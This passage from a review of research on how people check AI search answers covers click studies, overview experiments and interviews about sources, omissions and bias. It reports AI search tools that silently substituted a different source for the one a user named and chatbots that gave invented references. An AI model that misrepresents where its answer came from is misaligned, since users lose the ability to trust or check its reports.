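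In the next study, 22 people used the whole system for 22 tasks, and it had to find the screens itself. Its coverage was now only slightly higher than that of people who searched by hand. The difference was not significant for tasks in one app (p = 0.070) or in several (p = 0.449), and accuracy did not differ significantly either. Participants could take control when the system went wrong, and they did so in about a third of the tasks.

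For tasks in several apps, participants were more confident in the result when they used DroidRetriever (an average of 4.5 out of 5) than when they searched by hand (4.0), even though coverage and accuracy did not detectably improve. They also felt more certain about the information available. The screenshots may have contributed, but so may the display of the system's progress or the much lower effort. Bian and colleagues never compared the same report with and without screenshots, so none of their studies can isolate the effect of the screenshots.

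The system beat two AI search tools, ChatGPT and Alibaba's Qwen, on coverage and accuracy. Part of this advantage came from the tasks, because nine of the 22 required information that the search tools could not reach, such as a shopping cart or a list of saved songs in an app the user had logged into.

The search tools also failed on some public pages. When they could not read the source the user had named, they often switched to another one without notifying the user. The researchers give three examples: reviews of a loudspeaker on the social media app Rednote, a band's popular songs on Spotify, and travel guides from three named platforms. They do not report how often this happened.

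This silent substitution is a form of omission that can go unnoticed in a well-supported report. If a user asks what Rednote users think of a loudspeaker and the answer summarises a different site, every citation may be accurate while the requested opinions are missing. A screenshot makes the switch easy to notice because it shows which app or site the words came from, which a bare citation number does not. DroidRetriever can also use a different app when the one a user names is unavailable, but it displays the apps it searches.

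The last study was a set of interviews with 13 new participants, four of whom worked professionally with mobile agents. The participants carried out tasks by hand, with AI search, with two other phone agents and with DroidRetriever. All 13 said that clear sources were the main factor in their trust. They wanted a report to name the platform, seller or author behind each important point. One said that "ultimately my decisions are based on the references I can directly inspect".

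Participants in He and Liu's study, by contrast, opened few sources. The two findings are compatible if a clear source reassures people whether or not they inspect it, as the idea of social proof predicts. The interviewees had also just used a system built around visible sources, and its developers were asking the questions. Their answers are good evidence of what they valued in a report, but weaker evidence of what they would normally check.

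When asked about omissions, 12 of the 13 interviewees preferred to search by hand or to find sources themselves and give them to the system, while one kept asking the system to improve its answer. Finding sources themselves is sensible, because a system that has missed a source once may well miss it again. But people can only do this after they notice a gap, and the interviewees had just compared five ways of doing similar tasks, which makes gaps much easier to notice than reading a single report does.

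Six of the 13 participants wanted to read the report first and keep the original screens as a backup, while the others preferred to go straight to the screens. One said that even when the report left out a detail, they could still look at the full screenshot. Keeping the whole screenshot therefore helps users find omissions that a cropped quotation would not show, but only in the part of the page the system scrolled through. A condition near the bottom of a long page might be missing from both the report and the screenshot.

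### What a highlighted snapshot proves

If the software captured the page faithfully, a highlighted snapshot proves that certain words were on it at the time. This is useful because prices, weather forecasts and news pages change, and some pages look different to each user, so a link may lead to something that doesn't match the report.

A highlighted screenshot does not prove that the words in it are true. An advertisement looks as authentic in a screenshot as a medical guideline, and a bright box around the text may make it seem more authoritative. Several of DroidRetriever's interviewees worried about covert advertising, so they wanted more sources. The name of the site or author, if the screenshot shows it, is more useful than the highlighting for judging whether the text is true.

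The mark also doesn't show that the report kept the context. For ChatGPT's misleading answer about extreme weather, a box around the figures 25 and 219 would seem to confirm the claim if it left out the sentence about the 29 events researchers could investigate. Readers can find that sentence on an uncropped page, but the box draws their attention away from it.

A snapshot also can't show whether other pages agree. The supplement report could include a genuine, highlighted snapshot of each small trial and still leave out the large one.

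The cost model shows how such images could increase checking without exposing that gap. In the earlier example, clicking a citation to look for an omission was not worthwhile because it took 2 minutes and saved an expected 0.9 minutes. If a snapshot cuts the check to 12 seconds, checking becomes worthwhile. But seeing that the words match should barely change the reader's estimate of the chance of an omission.

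## Click records and surveys of ordinary use

Most of the people in these experiments knew that researchers wanted their opinion of an answer, which may have made them read more carefully than usual. Browsing records cover people's own searches over days or weeks, but they show only what people clicked, not why. Researchers can use surveys to ask about reasons and opinions, but the answers depend on people noticing and remembering what they do.

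### What people do after a Google search

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from an online panel that the research company Ipsos recruits from home addresses. Software they had installed recorded every web address they visited. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches. The software did not record what was on the results pages, so Pew ran each search again in April to see whether it produced an AI summary, and about 18 per cent did. Pew then looked at what each person did after visiting a results page.

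| Next action | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site (calculated) | 65% | 69% |

The 1 per cent is the closest figure here to a rate of source checking in ordinary use, but it is probably too low. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary. If a summary cited different pages in April than in March, Pew would have counted a click on one of the March sources in another row of the table. Pew also credited the summary with clicks on pages that appeared both there and among the ordinary results, which pushed the figure up. Even if the true rate was five times as high, people would still have opened no source on 95 per cent of these pages.

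The comparison between the two columns has a different weakness, because Google does not show summaries at random. They appeared for 8 per cent of searches of one or two words and 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not click on anything, with or without a summary, whereas someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google made a similar objection, saying the study had a "skewed queryset".

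Pew's researchers later tried to allow for this. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, fitted a model that adjusts for each person's habits and for some features of the search. In the model, the odds of a click on a page with a summary are eˣ times the odds on a page without one, where

x = −0.681 + 0.0194 × number of words + 0.123 if the search is a question + 0.124 if it has a noun and a verb

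Assuming the researchers entered the raw number of words, the odds of a click are 46 per cent lower with a summary for a three-word search that is neither a question nor a sentence. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, they are 21 per cent lower. The gap is smallest for the kind of search that most often produces a summary, although the estimates for the last two terms in the formula could be due to chance. The model can't adjust for what people wanted from a search, and Chapekis and colleagues say it does not establish cause.

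### Switching AI Overviews off

An experiment can settle cause and effect by hiding the summary from some people who would otherwise have seen it. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. In January 2026 the participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. A random 396 of them saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95 per cent of these two groups noticed no change or were unsure. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode for every search.

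The table gives results from the paper's April 2026 first draft. It counts clicks to outside websites, including those to sources cited in an overview but excluding clicks on advertisements.

| Measure | Overviews left on | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, when Google had an overview to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search, when it had none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click, when Google had an overview to show | 72% | 54% |
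| Searches without a click, when it had none | 50% | 47% |

A revision in June changed these figures only slightly. According to PPC Land, overviews reduced clicks by 39.8 per cent and increased searches without a click by 34.5 per cent. As expected, the two groups behaved much the same when Google had no overview for the extension to remove.

The table also indicates roughly how far an observational comparison like Pew's could mislead. Among people who saw Google as usual, 72 per cent of searches with an overview ended without a click, against 50 per cent of searches without one, a difference of 22 percentage points. Hiding the overviews reduced the share from 72 to 54 per cent, or 18 points. Differences between searches that produce overviews and those that don't therefore explain only about 4 of the 22 points. This is reassuring for Pew's conclusion, although the experiment took place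 ten months later, left out phones, and found overviews on about 41 per cent of searches.

The absolute rates differ much more. In the experiment, 28 per cent of searches with an overview led to at least one click, compared with 9 per cent of visits in Pew's data. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited was among the results it collected in April, while the experiment's extension recorded clicks directly.

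Agarwal and Sen add in an article for the website ProMarket that citations inside overviews produced about 8 per cent of all clicks. That is about 3 citation clicks per 100 overviews if they mean clicks on pages with an overview, or about 10 if they mean clicks from all searches. Both figures are higher than Pew's, but people still did not open any source in most overviews.

Most of the lost clicks were probably not source checks, because without an overview people have no answer to check and open a page to find one. On the page, they still see things a summary might leave out, such as the author's name, the date or a warning halfway down. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. It received 0.23 clicks per search when the extension hid an overview at the top of the page and 0.12 when the overview was visible.

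Searching again is a better way to find an omission than clicking a citation, so it also matters whether overviews lead people to search less. The experiment showed no sign that they do. People who saw Google as usual averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and those with hidden overviews made about 5 fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the standard error was 8.6 searches, so the experiment could have missed a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

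Google argues that the clicks people still make are of higher quality. Reid (2025), Google's head of search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been relatively stable and that people were happier with the experience. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in time spent on the page, use of the back button or visits of under ten seconds when overviews were hidden. If overviews mainly saved people from pointless visits, visits should have been shorter on average without them.

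They also found no difference in satisfaction. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Participants gave these ratings once, after two weeks, so we can learn little from them about any particular answer. We also can't tell from them whether the answers were right, since people can be satisfied with wrong answers.

### Using only AI Mode

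In *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues (2026) describe a similar experiment with 1,100 people. One group used Google without AI Overviews or AI Mode, and another had only AI Mode. The experiment lasted a week, according to Dobler (2026) in *Studie: AI Mode senkt die Klickrate*. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research*, a summary for search marketers, that removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, while having only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points.

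The first of these results agrees well with Agarwal and Sen's. Their first draft shows a rise of 10 points over all searches, including those with no overview to hide, when the extension removed overviews. For AI Mode they found a fall of only 10 points. Part of the discrepancy may arise because they counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, and a long conversation offers more chances to click.

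People didn't like having only AI Mode. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered satisfaction, trust in the information found on Google, and the feeling of control over the search. Participants complained of fewer and less varied sources and of trouble reaching particular websites. The share who used a competing search engine rose by 11.2 percentage points. On a five-point scale, Agarwal and Sen's participants rated AI Mode more than a point lower than ordinary Google for both satisfaction and quality of information. Many dropped out or installed other software to get round it. Those who stayed were probably more tolerant of it, so the average opinion among all participants may have been lower still.

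These ratings are poor evidence of how people feel about AI Mode when they choose it, because the participants had to use it for every search, including those that only needed a link to their bank. Trust in AI-generated information in general hardly differed between Agarwal and Sen's three groups, at 3.2 or 3.3 out of 5. That fits Lee and See's idea of specificity, since a person can lose confidence in one product without changing their view of the technology.

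In the AI Mode results, people clicked less and also trusted the information less, whereas the anti-monitoring theory treats less checking as a sign of more trust. This makes it hard to infer trust from clicks. An interface can discourage clicking simply by making other pages harder to reach.

### What a missing click can mean

AI has little to do with most searches that end without a click. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* quotes an estimate that as many as 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside site. In the revised results of the Agarwal and Sen experiment, 73 of every 100 searches with an overview ended that way, compared with 54 of every 100 when the extension hid the overview. If overviews never prompt extra clicks, they account for 19 of those 73 searches, or about a quarter.

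Five people could see the overview about the blood-pressure supplement and click on nothing, each for a different reason. The first only wants to know whether it comes as a tablet, and the overview answers that, which search researchers call "good abandonment". The second believes the overview and orders a bottle. The third is idly curious and soon forgets the answer. The fourth is a pharmacist who knows about the large trial and thinks the overview is wrong. The fifth scrolls past without reading it. Their browsing records are identical, but only the second person relied on the overview in a way that could do harm.

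In the cost model, the curious reader doesn't check because L, the loss from a mistake, is close to zero, and the buyer doesn't because p, the estimated chance of a fault, is low. For someone on a phone, the obstacle may be c, the effort of checking, since Chapekis and colleagues note that a mobile screen may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". To measure trust through clicks, an experimenter would have to hold the stakes and the effort constant, but both vary in ordinary browsing.

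Agarwal and Sen asked participants before the experiment how far they trusted AI-generated information, which allows a rough test of how much trust contributes. When overviews were visible, people who answered 4 or 5 out of 5 made 0.098 fewer clicks per search than less trusting people. When the extension hid the overviews, the gap was 0.022. We would expect this difference if trusting people read the overview instead of visiting a website. But the change in the gap, 0.076, has a standard error of 0.054 and could easily be due to chance.

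Overviews also replaced many site visits among participants who trusted AI information less, reducing their clicks by 0.191 per search. Comfort with AI tools made a clearer difference than trust. Overviews reduced clicks by 0.275 per search among people who were comfortable with such tools and by 0.147 among the rest. The reduction was also larger among people over 37. Habit and ease of use may therefore explain some of the reduction that might otherwise be attributed to trust.

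### What people say they do

Surveys can reach people whose browsing is not recorded. In August 2026, 77 per cent of American adults told Pew that they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and another 9 per cent were not sure how often they saw one (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who said they see them often or extremely often rose from 45 per cent in 2025 to 59 per cent in 2026. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have got better at noticing them.

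Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reports that 60 per cent of American adults read AI Overviews. This figure and the percentage who come across summaries are from different questions, so the difference between them does not show how many people see summaries and ignore them.

People also keep using AI tools that they have caught making mistakes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of Americans who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people think a tool is accurate. The 57 per cent depends on what people notice, so it is not an error rate, and people are much more likely to notice a wrong date than a missing trial.

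Surveys can make checking look more common than click records do, even when everyone answers honestly. One reason is that a survey counts people, whereas a click record counts searches. Agarwal and Sen's participants made about 98 searches in two weeks, and about 41 per cent of these produced an overview, so each person would have seen about 40. If a person opens a source on 1 per cent of overviews, the chance of opening at least one in two weeks is

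1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

So a third of people could truthfully say they had opened a source in the past fortnight, while the click record showed a rate of 1 per cent. Similarly, participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked 9.77 per cent of cited answers, but 42 per cent of participants checked at least one. Heavy users widen the gap if they check a smaller share of their searches than other people do, because someone who makes 500 searches counts once in a survey and 500 times in a click record.

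Other reasons involve memory and self-image. People may remember the evening they spent reading about a diagnosis and forget fifty searches for opening hours. They may also say they check sources because they know that careful people do. Some do admit to relying on the results page. A survey by the consultancy Bain & Company, which Columbia Journalism Review quotes, found that 80 per cent of consumers rely on AI summaries or search previews, without clicking, at least 40 per cent of the time. Because "at least 40 per cent" covers such a wide range, this result is compatible with almost any recorded click rate.

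Finally, a click record misses checks that don't involve a citation. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten American adults use search engines for news at least sometimes, and that a common reason is to find out if a story is true. Someone who doubts an AI summary and searches for the story again has made a serious attempt to check it, which Pew's browsing data would count as continuing to search Google. But the new search may well produce another AI summary, which could draw on many of the same pages.

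## Interviews and observed sessions: how people judge accuracy, bias and gaps

Interviewers can ask people why they did or didn't open a source, and can watch them use their own tools while saying what they are thinking (the think-aloud method). The interviews below show people's reasons for trusting or checking a report, but not how common each reason is, because the samples are all small and researchers chose most participants for particular habits or expertise.

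### Familiar names in the source list

The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research centre, interviewed 53 people in India and the United States in October 2025. All of them used AI chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens, demonstrated how they used chatbots and went through old conversations. CNTI's *About This Study* explains that the researchers looked for as much variety as possible in age, income, education and politics. This helps bring out different ways of thinking, but the sample does not mirror the population. CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization* therefore avoids figures for how often people did things, although it uses words such as "most".

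According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees tended to take the presence of linked sources as an assurance of accuracy. They typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links to see which sites were there, then judged the answer by the reputation of those sites. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Ding and colleagues predicted this effect from the idea of anti-monitoring.

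Many interviewees also assumed that the chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it linked to, as a person would. This assumption implies that the answer reflects its sources, so a reader only has to judge whether the sources are good.

Researchers at Northwestern University's Generative AI in the Newsroom initiative heard similar reasoning from 20 people. Team member Nick Hagar previewed the findings at a panel described in CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). Participants scanned citations for outlets such as the New York Times or CNN, often without clicking. Some called this "a transitive property," meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust what the AI was telling them.

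That argument assumes that CNN is reliable and that the answer matches what CNN reported. A familiar name supports only the first assumption, and journalists in the EBU and BBC test found that answers often don't match their sources. Even if both assumptions hold, readers can't tell from the name what was in the articles the system didn't use.

GAIN's participants knew the answers were imperfect, but all 20 still preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. Hagar said the participants used chatbots to get oriented and went to established outlets for deeper research or high-stakes stories.

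### What makes people check

CNTI found that people checked answers mainly when the answer contradicted what they expected or when a mistake would have serious consequences. One Indian interviewee compared ChatGPT's answers about gold prices with their own thinking. People who asked about legal rights confirmed the answers on government or law firm websites. One American relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't much care about.

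Both reasons fit the cost model. High stakes raise L, the loss from a mistake, and a surprising answer raises p, the reader's estimate of the chance of a fault. But surprise does little to help readers notice omissions, because a missing study doesn't contradict anything they believe. An answer that gives only the reader's own side of a debate is even less likely to surprise them.

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, observed how people check AI search answers. They held 90-minute video sessions with 21 people who had a PhD or were working towards one. Seven participants used Perplexity, seven Bing Copilot and seven YouChat, and all also used Google for comparison. They asked technical questions from their own fields, then questions on debated topics, such as why zoos should exist. The researchers had already asked for their opinions, so they could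 give each person some questions that favoured their view and some that opposed it.

Participants hovered over an average of 2.95 sources and clicked on 1.72 when a question opposed their view, compared with 1.08 and 0.48 when it favoured their view. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text swaps the hover and click figures for opposing questions.) People probably check more than usual when they know a researcher is watching, so the difference is more informative than the rates themselves. It suggests that people check less when a one-sided answer supports their view.

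Past mistakes did not deter CNTI's interviewees from using chatbots. Well over half remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, although few could describe a particular case. They had little patience with errors in news articles, but would correct a chatbot and ask again. The researchers suggest that being able to reply makes people more forgiving.

### How sixteen researchers checked

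Academic researchers should be good at checking, since they assess sources as part of their work. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched eleven doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers work for half an hour on tasks from their own research. Participants chose their own tools, most often ChatGPT. They did not know beforehand that the study was about checking, so they had less reason to check more than they usually would.

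Participants often decided that checking was not worth the effort. Six of the 16 noticed inaccuracies but disregarded them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 but said it amounted to the same thing. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out may never happen. People who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies and looked into them, while those new to it often accepted what they read, even though they had the most to gain from checking.

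Style also affected participants' decisions. One went back to a paper because the summary didn't sound like its authors, and another because the chatbot had merged two items in a list. References in academic format reassured some people but worried others who had seen invented ones before. Many answers began by paraphrasing the question, which made them look relevant even when the rest was about something else. One participant asked about people with a particular impairment and got an answer that mentioned it at the top but then described results for blind people.

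A single successful check could also lead someone to stop checking. One participant looked up a quotation from a summary and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant decided the quotation was correct and did not look up the next two.

The table gives the main ways in which participants checked, and examples of how each went wrong.

| Check | What went wrong |
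|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot for sources | One person asked three times and got invented references and the same two links, which were only partly relevant |
| Following a link to see if the source exists | Some links led to missing pages or the wrong page |
| Judging a source by its journal or author | The answer sometimes left out the publisher, so people had to look elsewhere |
| Searching a paper for the chatbot's words | "Mind perception theory" found nothing, because the paper only had "mind perception" |
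| Asking the chatbot to explain itself | One person was still confused and went back to a paper they already knew |

Checking can create omissions. One participant, who did not want systematic reviews, rejected a possibly useful paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it as one.

Most of these checks concern what an answer contains. Participants came closest to looking for omissions when three of them noticed that a long answer cited at most five sources, although the full list was much longer (33 in one case). Two of the three became suspicious and went through the list.

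The study probably misses much of what happens in ordinary reading. Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe most quick decisions not to check, because people don't say aloud what they hardly think about. The reasons the researchers recorded come from the more deliberate decisions.

### Neutral or one-sided?

CNTI's interviewees disagreed about how biased chatbots are. Some worried about bias, and at least one feared that chatbots might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. Others thought chatbots were less biased than the news media. One described them as "nothing but a library", and one American argued that a chatbot cannot be biased because it has no opinions. Some thought an answer that linked to different viewpoints must be neutral.

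CNTI's *Case Studies* describes an American who wished for an app that would give strong Republican views, strong Democratic views and views in between. This person felt that Gemini was "pretty unbiased" and could give both sides of a story. Being able to look things up gave them confidence, but they almost never did.

Only one of the 53 interviewees asked how much of an answer came from each source, and whether it might be 70 per cent Fox News rather than an even split with CNN. The question matters because Huang and colleagues found that the shares can be uneven, and a list of links doesn't show them.

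The participants in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' sessions were much more critical. The researchers used participants' comments to identify 16 limitations of what they call answer engines. Six concern missing material or a misleading impression of breadth.

| Limitation | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too little detail | 21 of 21 |
| Only one side of a debated question | 19 of 21 |
| Selective use of a source | 19 of 21 |
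| Too few sources | 19 of 21 |
| More sources listed than used | 13 of 21 |
| Different sources with the same content | 12 of 21 |

Several participants found evidence of one-sidedness by opening the sources, which sometimes contained opposing arguments that the answers had left out. One noticed that an answer gave only the arguments that suited the question, although the cited pages discussed positives and negatives. Another compared the one-sidedness to being told "you're right" and then given the reasons.

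Participants in the two studies may have judged differently because they saw different things. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' participants knew their technical subjects well and could compare each answer with Google's results. The researchers also examined whether participants perceived any bias, which invites criticism. Most of CNTI's interviewees saw an answer and a list of reputable names. This pattern fits research on omission neglect, since people notice gaps more readily when they have something to compare.

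The counts in the table therefore do not estimate how many ordinary users would complain, and the products have changed since 2024. However, *DeepTRACE*, the audit that grew out of these sessions, reported that one-sided answers were still common in 2025.

### Four suspicions about missing material

People who suspect a gap may think the search was too shallow, the system could not reach the right sources, the summary cut too much, or someone withheld material on purpose.

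User comments about Ai2 Scholar QA, a free tool that writes reports from scientific papers, are some of the most direct evidence. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's first nine weeks of public use, when 8,219 visitors asked about 30,200 questions. It sorts 383 neutral or negative comments into five categories. The most common was a request for more detail, followed by incorrect or missing references. The paper does not give a count for each category, and the second combines two faults, so the number of people who complained of missing references is unknown.

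One of those comments clearly describes an omission. The user objected that the report analysed only one model, "but there are more". This sounds like a complaint about a shallow search, the first of the four suspicions. A participant in *When Should I Trust This?* similarly wondered whether a chatbot would look up the right information, and 19 participants in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study wanted more sources.

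Frequent users of deep research tools have also asked for wider searches. For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight of them before building a research agent that users can watch and interrupt. One said that OpenAI's tool showed that it was searching or reading, but not what it was searching for or reading. The same person sometimes wanted an agent to explore more broadly instead of "getting stuck in certain details". No user quoted in the paper accuses a tool of leaving out a particular source. The comments are stronger evidence that users want more control over the search than that they suspect gaps.

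There is fairly good evidence that people suspect a shallow search when papers are missing, but they may be wrong about the cause. Scholar QA retrieves up to 256 excerpts and 20 abstracts for a question, keeps the best 50 passages, and then has a language model pick out relevant quotations. The search may have found a missing paper that a later step dropped.

Few users mention sources that the AI can't access. The clearest example comes from *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (Capra and Arguello, 2023), a study of ten students using a chatbot beside a search engine. One student didn't know whether the chatbot had access to library articles or only to open material, and worried about "what maybe you're missing out on". The chatbot didn't search at all and answered only from what the model had learned in training, but several students believed it was summarising the search results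 next to it.

The evidence that access is a problem is much stronger. Scholar QA can search the abstracts of more than 100 million papers but the full text of only 11.7 million, so it cannot find a result that appears only in the body of a paper outside the smaller collection. On the open web, many publishers have tried to block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. CJR warns that readers may not realise their information is incomplete as a result. Users may therefore not mention the problem because they can see so little of it.

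Excessive compression is the best supported of the four suspicions because a reader can confirm it by opening the source. One Indian interviewee described by CNTI regularly compared ChatGPT's summaries with the full linked articles and found that the summaries sometimes left out information. All the participants in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study wanted more detail, as did the largest group of Scholar QA's critics. Some of them may simply have preferred longer answers, and wanting more detail does not show that the missing detail would have changed the conclusion.

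There is little evidence that people suspect AI search systems of deliberately withholding information. One participant in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study called a system "manipulative" because it took only some of the information and showed one side. The system may only have been matching the slant of the question, as the researchers believe these systems often do. The CNTI interviewee who feared hidden promotion and the DroidRetriever interviewees who worried about covert advertising suspected a commercial motive. None of these people identified anything that a company had deliberately left out of an answer.

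### How people test for completeness, and where the tests fail

People can test a report by looking for things they already know. CNTI's interviewees caught gaps this way. One recognised a football schedule as last year's, and another saw that the linked articles on a fast-moving story were a month old. Both were already well informed, and someone who needs a report because they know little about the subject can hardly use this test.

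Checking a report for familiar items can also mislead people who know something about the subject, because they tend to know the famous items, which are the easiest for a system to find. Suppose a report has a 95 per cent chance of including each famous study and a 40 per cent chance of including each obscure one (the figures are invented). A reader who looks for three famous studies will find all three about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³), even though the report misses most of the obscure ones. If the reader could look for three obscure studies, they would find all three only about 6 per cent of the time (0.4³).

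Capra and Arguello worry about a similar mistake with statements, which they call trust transference. For example, a reader who recognises two of three listed causes of income disparity may assume that the third is also true. Capra and Arguello did not test for this, but several of their students said they trusted the chatbot more when it agreed with what they knew.

Length is an easier test because it requires no knowledge of the subject. In the audit that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran alongside their sessions, Perplexity gave the longest answers but performed worst on several measures. They conclude that longer answers did not contain more diverse views. The comparison shows that a long answer can be one-sided, but with only three products, it can't rule out that a given system covers more when it writes more.

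Some people count sources, although participants in *When Should I Trust This?* disagreed on how many were enough. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that citing more often did not predict greater accuracy among chatbots, which averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 links per answer. A long list may also include sources that contributed nothing to the answer. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' sessions, Perplexity always displayed five sources but cited an average of 2.6. It once retrieved eight sources, many of them duplicates under different numbers.

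The variety of sources is a better test than their number, because ten copies of a press release give no more information than one. But even links to several outlets can come from a narrow range. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations by models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. About 9 per cent were to news sources, and these were heavily concentrated on a few outlets and had a pronounced liberal leaning. Neither the leaning nor the quality of the news sources significantly affected users' satisfaction, so people may not notice the narrow range, or may not mind it.

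Asking a second tool seems to be the most common check among CNTI's interviewees, and some of the academic researchers did it too. One compared Gemini's answer with another chatbot's and was pleased to find "some common answer". Yang found that models from different companies cite different news sources, so a second tool can turn up something new. This check works less well if both tools tend to miss the same things, for example because a publisher blocks them both.

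Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a report omits an important study, and a second tool doesn't mention such a study either. The reader's estimate should fall to about 11 per cent if the second tool would have found an omitted study 70 per cent of the time, but only to about 26 per cent if it would have found one 20 per cent of the time. The reader can't easily tell which case applies, because the tools agree in both.

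Rewording the question for the same tool may help even less. One of Capra and Arguello's students found that rewording a question produced many different answers from a search engine but "around the same answer" from the chatbot. That chatbot had no access to the web, so a current tool might do better.

A newer option is to let users watch the search. Pan and colleagues had 15 frequent users of deep research tools try their system, which displays each search and page as a diagram and lets users change direction. On average, participants rated it 4.8 out of 5 for showing the research process and 4.5 for satisfaction with the results. One said the result felt like something under their control rather than "randomly opening a mystery box". However, Pan and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether the users' reports were more complete, so some of the participants' confidence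 could come from the feeling of control.

One participant did find something new by following a source. While using the system to collect job opportunities, he traced one that interested him to a small forum about studying abroad, where he had never thought to look. He then found more useful information there.

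## Experiments on perceived objectivity and missing material

People who call a report objective may be judging its tone, its selection of material or its conclusion. A report can get any one of the three right and the other two wrong, as each of these invented answers about the blood-pressure supplement does.

| Answer | Neutral tone | Balanced selection | True conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three trials found average falls of 4 to 6 millimetres. The supplement appears to lower blood pressure." | Yes | No | No |
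| "Great news! Three trials found a benefit and only one found none, so it works!" | No | Yes | No |
| "Only a fool would buy this. A trial of 1,200 people shows that it does next to nothing." | No | No | Yes |

Readers can judge a report's tone from the text alone, but they need to know what other evidence exists to judge its selection. They also need to know how much weight each piece of evidence deserves to judge its conclusion. A reader who knows neither may take a neutral tone as a sign that the selection and conclusion are sound, especially if they already believe that machines are impartial. An experiment that tests whether readers notice a slanted selection therefore has to change what a text includes while keeping its tone much the same.

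### One-sided summaries of a balanced page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About 400 people saw only the results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summary from the same results and was instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

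The summary changed people's opinions, even though it contained only information from the results and everything it left out was on the same page. The table shows the differences from the group without a summary, on six-point scales where a positive number means a more favourable view of the product or practice.

| Measure | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.375 | −0.398 |
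| Intention to use it | +0.146 | −0.347 |
| Policy views | +0.063 | −0.340 |

People who saw opposite summaries of the same results differed by about 0.77 points in their attitudes. Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries affected attitudes, intentions and policy views, but only the harm summaries had a statistically significant effect on the last two. This doesn't show that harm summaries are more persuasive, because the difference between the effects of the two kinds of summary could be due to chance. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

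These averages include people who ignored the summary. The published statistics imply that about three quarters of the people shown a summary (1,209 of 1,608) said they had read it. If it influenced only them, it shifted their attitudes by about half a point. People spent no longer on pages with a summary than on pages without one. Since the summary added 100 words, they may have read less of the results, including those that disagreed with it.

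Participants then rated how far they trusted the summary to provide accurate information. Neither its stance (p = 0.386) nor its position (p = 0.943) made a significant difference. Every summary was one-sided, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted a balanced one more. Participants may not have noticed the slant, or they may have noticed it and marked down both kinds of summary equally. The researchers asked them about trust and usefulness, but not about neutrality.

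Readers did find the harm summaries more useful. Xu and colleagues suggest that a warning may signal objectivity and caution, but we would then expect trust to rise too. The difference was also tiny. Stance explains about 0.6 per cent of the variation in usefulness ratings according to the paper's test statistic, although the paper reports 3 per cent.

The summaries that described only benefits had more influence on people who were less familiar with the subject and on people who trusted AI more. This fits the idea that readers need some knowledge of a subject to resist a one-sided account. But familiarity did not clearly change the effect of harm summaries on attitudes. Participants also rated their familiarity after seeing the page, which could have affected their ratings.

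### Fairness and agreement

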